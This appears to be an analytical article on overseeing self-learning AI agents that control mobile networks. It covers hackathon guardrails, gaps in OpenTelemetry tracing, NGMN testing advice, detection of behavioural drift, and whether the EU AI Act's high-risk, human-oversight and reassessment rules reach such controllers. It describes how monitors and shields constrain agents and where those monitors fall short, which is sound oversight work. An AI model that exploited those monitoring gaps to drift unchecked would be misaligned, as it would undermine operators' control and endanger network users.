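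At a TM Forum hackathon in Dallas, more than 200 developers built controls for a simulated autonomous network. The winning team's software monitored spending, recorded events and checked for performance drift. When an operation crossed a set limit, the software stopped it and passed the decision to a person. The hackathon did not show how well these controls would work on a live network.

Wu finds limits in OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does. It can trace each model call and tool call, but it cannot mark a step as high-risk and waiting for human approval. It also doesn't record the agent's reasoning or its confidence in a decision. An engineer could see that an agent has been inactive for ten minutes without knowing that it is waiting for approval.

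Continued learning makes reconstruction harder because the operator has to keep every version of the policy or enough data to rebuild it. A log with only the product name and release number would not identify the policy that put a cell to sleep.

### Validation before and after updates

Before an agent joins others on a network, NGMN wants it to pass tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes cannot affect customers. Engineers should also try its proposed changes on a digital twin. On the live network, the agent should first work under close supervision and gain autonomy as its results justify it. After each action, monitoring should confirm that service has recovered and that the agent's behaviour is still within expected bounds.

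Laurent Leboucher, NGMN's chairman and Orange's chief technology officer, accepts that tests will not remove all risk. In NGMN's announcement of the report, he calls the adoption of AI agents a learning process in which "operators will have to take controlled risks". He means that the operators are learning, but a controller that learns by exploring on live traffic also takes risks, and customers bear part of them. Leboucher does not say how large a controlled risk may be or who should agree to it.

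NGMN recognizes that a certified agent may no longer pass its tests after it has adapted through learning. It asks operators to monitor and control any learning, but it sets no interval or trigger for a new test. It lists self-modification in live operation among the questions that the industry is still debating.

Wu's draft describes an agent's life cycle, from tests before deployment to later upgrades of its model, tools, instructions or memory. Between upgrades, Wu treats gradual changes in behaviour mainly as drift, a loss of performance or alignment with the intended behaviour. Wu notes that current methods usually find drift only in retrospect and do not trigger an intervention. A useful adaptation would also change an agent's behaviour, so a monitor that only detects change cannot distinguish learning from deterioration. The monitor would also have to compare results, for example by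 checking whether energy use has fallen without a rise in dropped calls.

### Does the EU AI Act make network controllers high-risk?

Annex III of the AI Act lists as high-risk AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. A mobile network looks like such infrastructure, but whether an AI system that controls one is high-risk depends on the operator's status, the meaning of "safety component" and the purpose that the supplier gives the system.

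Public mobile networks can qualify as critical digital infrastructure under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which include providers of public communications networks and services. However, the guidelines would classify an AI system as high-risk only if a member state has formally identified the company using it as a critical entity under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one operator but not at another.

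A supplier may not know which case applies, because the operator does not have to disclose its status. The Commission suggests that a critical operator can demand a compliant system in its contract. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, so the Commission infers that formal identification is necessary. This reading could change. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

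The meaning of "safety component" is a bigger obstacle. Under the Commission's draft, a safety component of critical infrastructure must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity by reducing risks of physical harm to people or damage to property. One example in the draft is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The draft expressly excludes AI that optimizes a network or predicts its load from the high-risk category. This exclusion covers most of the controllers that operators now use, including those for cell sleep and load balancing.

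The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states in its recitals that a system has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exclude systems intended solely for performance optimization, service efficiency or automation.

The best argument for reading "safety component" more widely relies on the consequences of failure. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidance says a system may be a safety component either because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger people or property. If a cell-sleep controller shuts down the only cell in a valley, someone there may be unable to call an ambulance. The controller might therefore count as a safety component even though its purpose is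 to save energy.

The Commission's examples partly support this argument. The draft classifies an intelligent traffic-light system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. It excludes a traffic platform that only analyses data and does not itself trigger changes that could affect safety. A cell-sleep controller acts directly, like the traffic lights, and its failure could also delay an ambulance. But the specific example of network optimization is stronger evidence than this analogy, and a traffic-light system also prevents collisions. The Commission also asks assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, which would distinguish a city with overlapping cells from the valley.

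The last condition is the system's intended purpose, which the supplier defines. A system that the supplier intends only to save energy has no safety purpose. The Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III, and that a supplier cannot exempt a high-risk system just by requiring a person to take part. A supplier also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into several agents, because the draft treats agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

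Because of this focus on purpose, a guardrail can fit the Omnibus's description of a safety function better than the controller it restrains. Suppose a supplier sells an energy-saving controller together with a learned shield that keeps emergency cells awake. The shield is meant to reduce a risk to people's safety, while the controller is meant only to improve efficiency. The Commission might still exclude the shield because it protects emergency calls and not the physical integrity of the network. If the shield did count as a safety function, the supplier would have a reason to leave it out or replace it with written rules.

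The broad claim is therefore wrong. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet all the conditions. An ordinary controller for energy or capacity probably doesn't qualify, but an AI system that a critical operator uses to prevent physical danger may. Whether the emergency cell qualifies is disputed.

### What the Act would require of a high-risk controller

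Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. An operator with 960,000 decisions a day could therefore let most proceed within fixed limits, provided engineers can detect a problem and intervene. A stop button that leaves the emergency cell asleep would not be enough, because the system must stop in a safe state.

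The Act also allows systems to keep learning after sale, but Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort the data the system uses later. Cell sleep can create this kind of feedback loop. When a controller puts a cell to sleep, the records show no traffic, so the controller treats the cell as unneeded. The developer would have to counter this, for instance by estimating demand from neighbouring cells or waking the cell at intervals to measure it.

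Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes through learning do not count as substantial if the supplier determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. For example, a supplier might document that a controller can move its sleep threshold between 3% and 8% of load but can never switch off the last cell in an area. Learning within those limits could continue without a new assessment. It is less certain whether limits alone are enough when nobody can predict which policy the controller will learn within them.

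The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those in critical infrastructure, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. For AI built into products that fall under EU safety legislation, the new date is 2 August 2028.

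Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives August 2028 as the start date for three of the new safety-component provisions as well. Suppliers should therefore check which wording applies to them in the eight months after December 2027, especially if their system's failure could endanger people.

Systems already on the market before the duties begin have a grace period and generally become subject to those duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This leaves open whether months of learning by a controller can amount to a change in its design.

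### Fixed models and continued learning

The requirements differ most in how they treat a controller that changes itself.

| Source | Treatment of learning after deployment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| NGMN | Expects agents to learn, under monitoring and control | When an agent has to be tested again |
| Wu | Plans for upgrades and treats gradual change mainly as drift | How to tell useful learning from drift |
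| TM Forum's certification | Expects operators to monitor drift and set thresholds | Whether evidence about one policy version covers the next |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Allows learning and exempts documented changes from a new assessment | How precisely a supplier must describe those changes |

The AI Act comes closest to a workable rule for continued learning, but most network controllers probably fall outside its high-risk category. NGMN's recommendations cover those controllers but are not binding. Suppliers build to 3GPP's Release 19, but it does not yet support online learning. An operator that wants a controller to learn on its live network therefore has to write such a rule into its own contract.

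One option is to borrow the approach of Article 43 and approve a range of behaviour instead of each new policy. The contract would state which settings the controller may try, how far service may fall during a trial, and which changes require a new test. Engineers would then test the shield that enforces the range, since the shield stays the same while the policy changes. It is easier to set a power limit than to define a range for an agent that can write its own sequence of commands, because nobody can list every sequence in advance.

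The contract would also have to quantify Leboucher's controlled risk. If the operator permits trials that may slow 1% of users in a district for up to 15 minutes, engineers can check whether the controller stayed within that limit. Without such a figure, the operator may not know how much risk it has accepted until customers complain.
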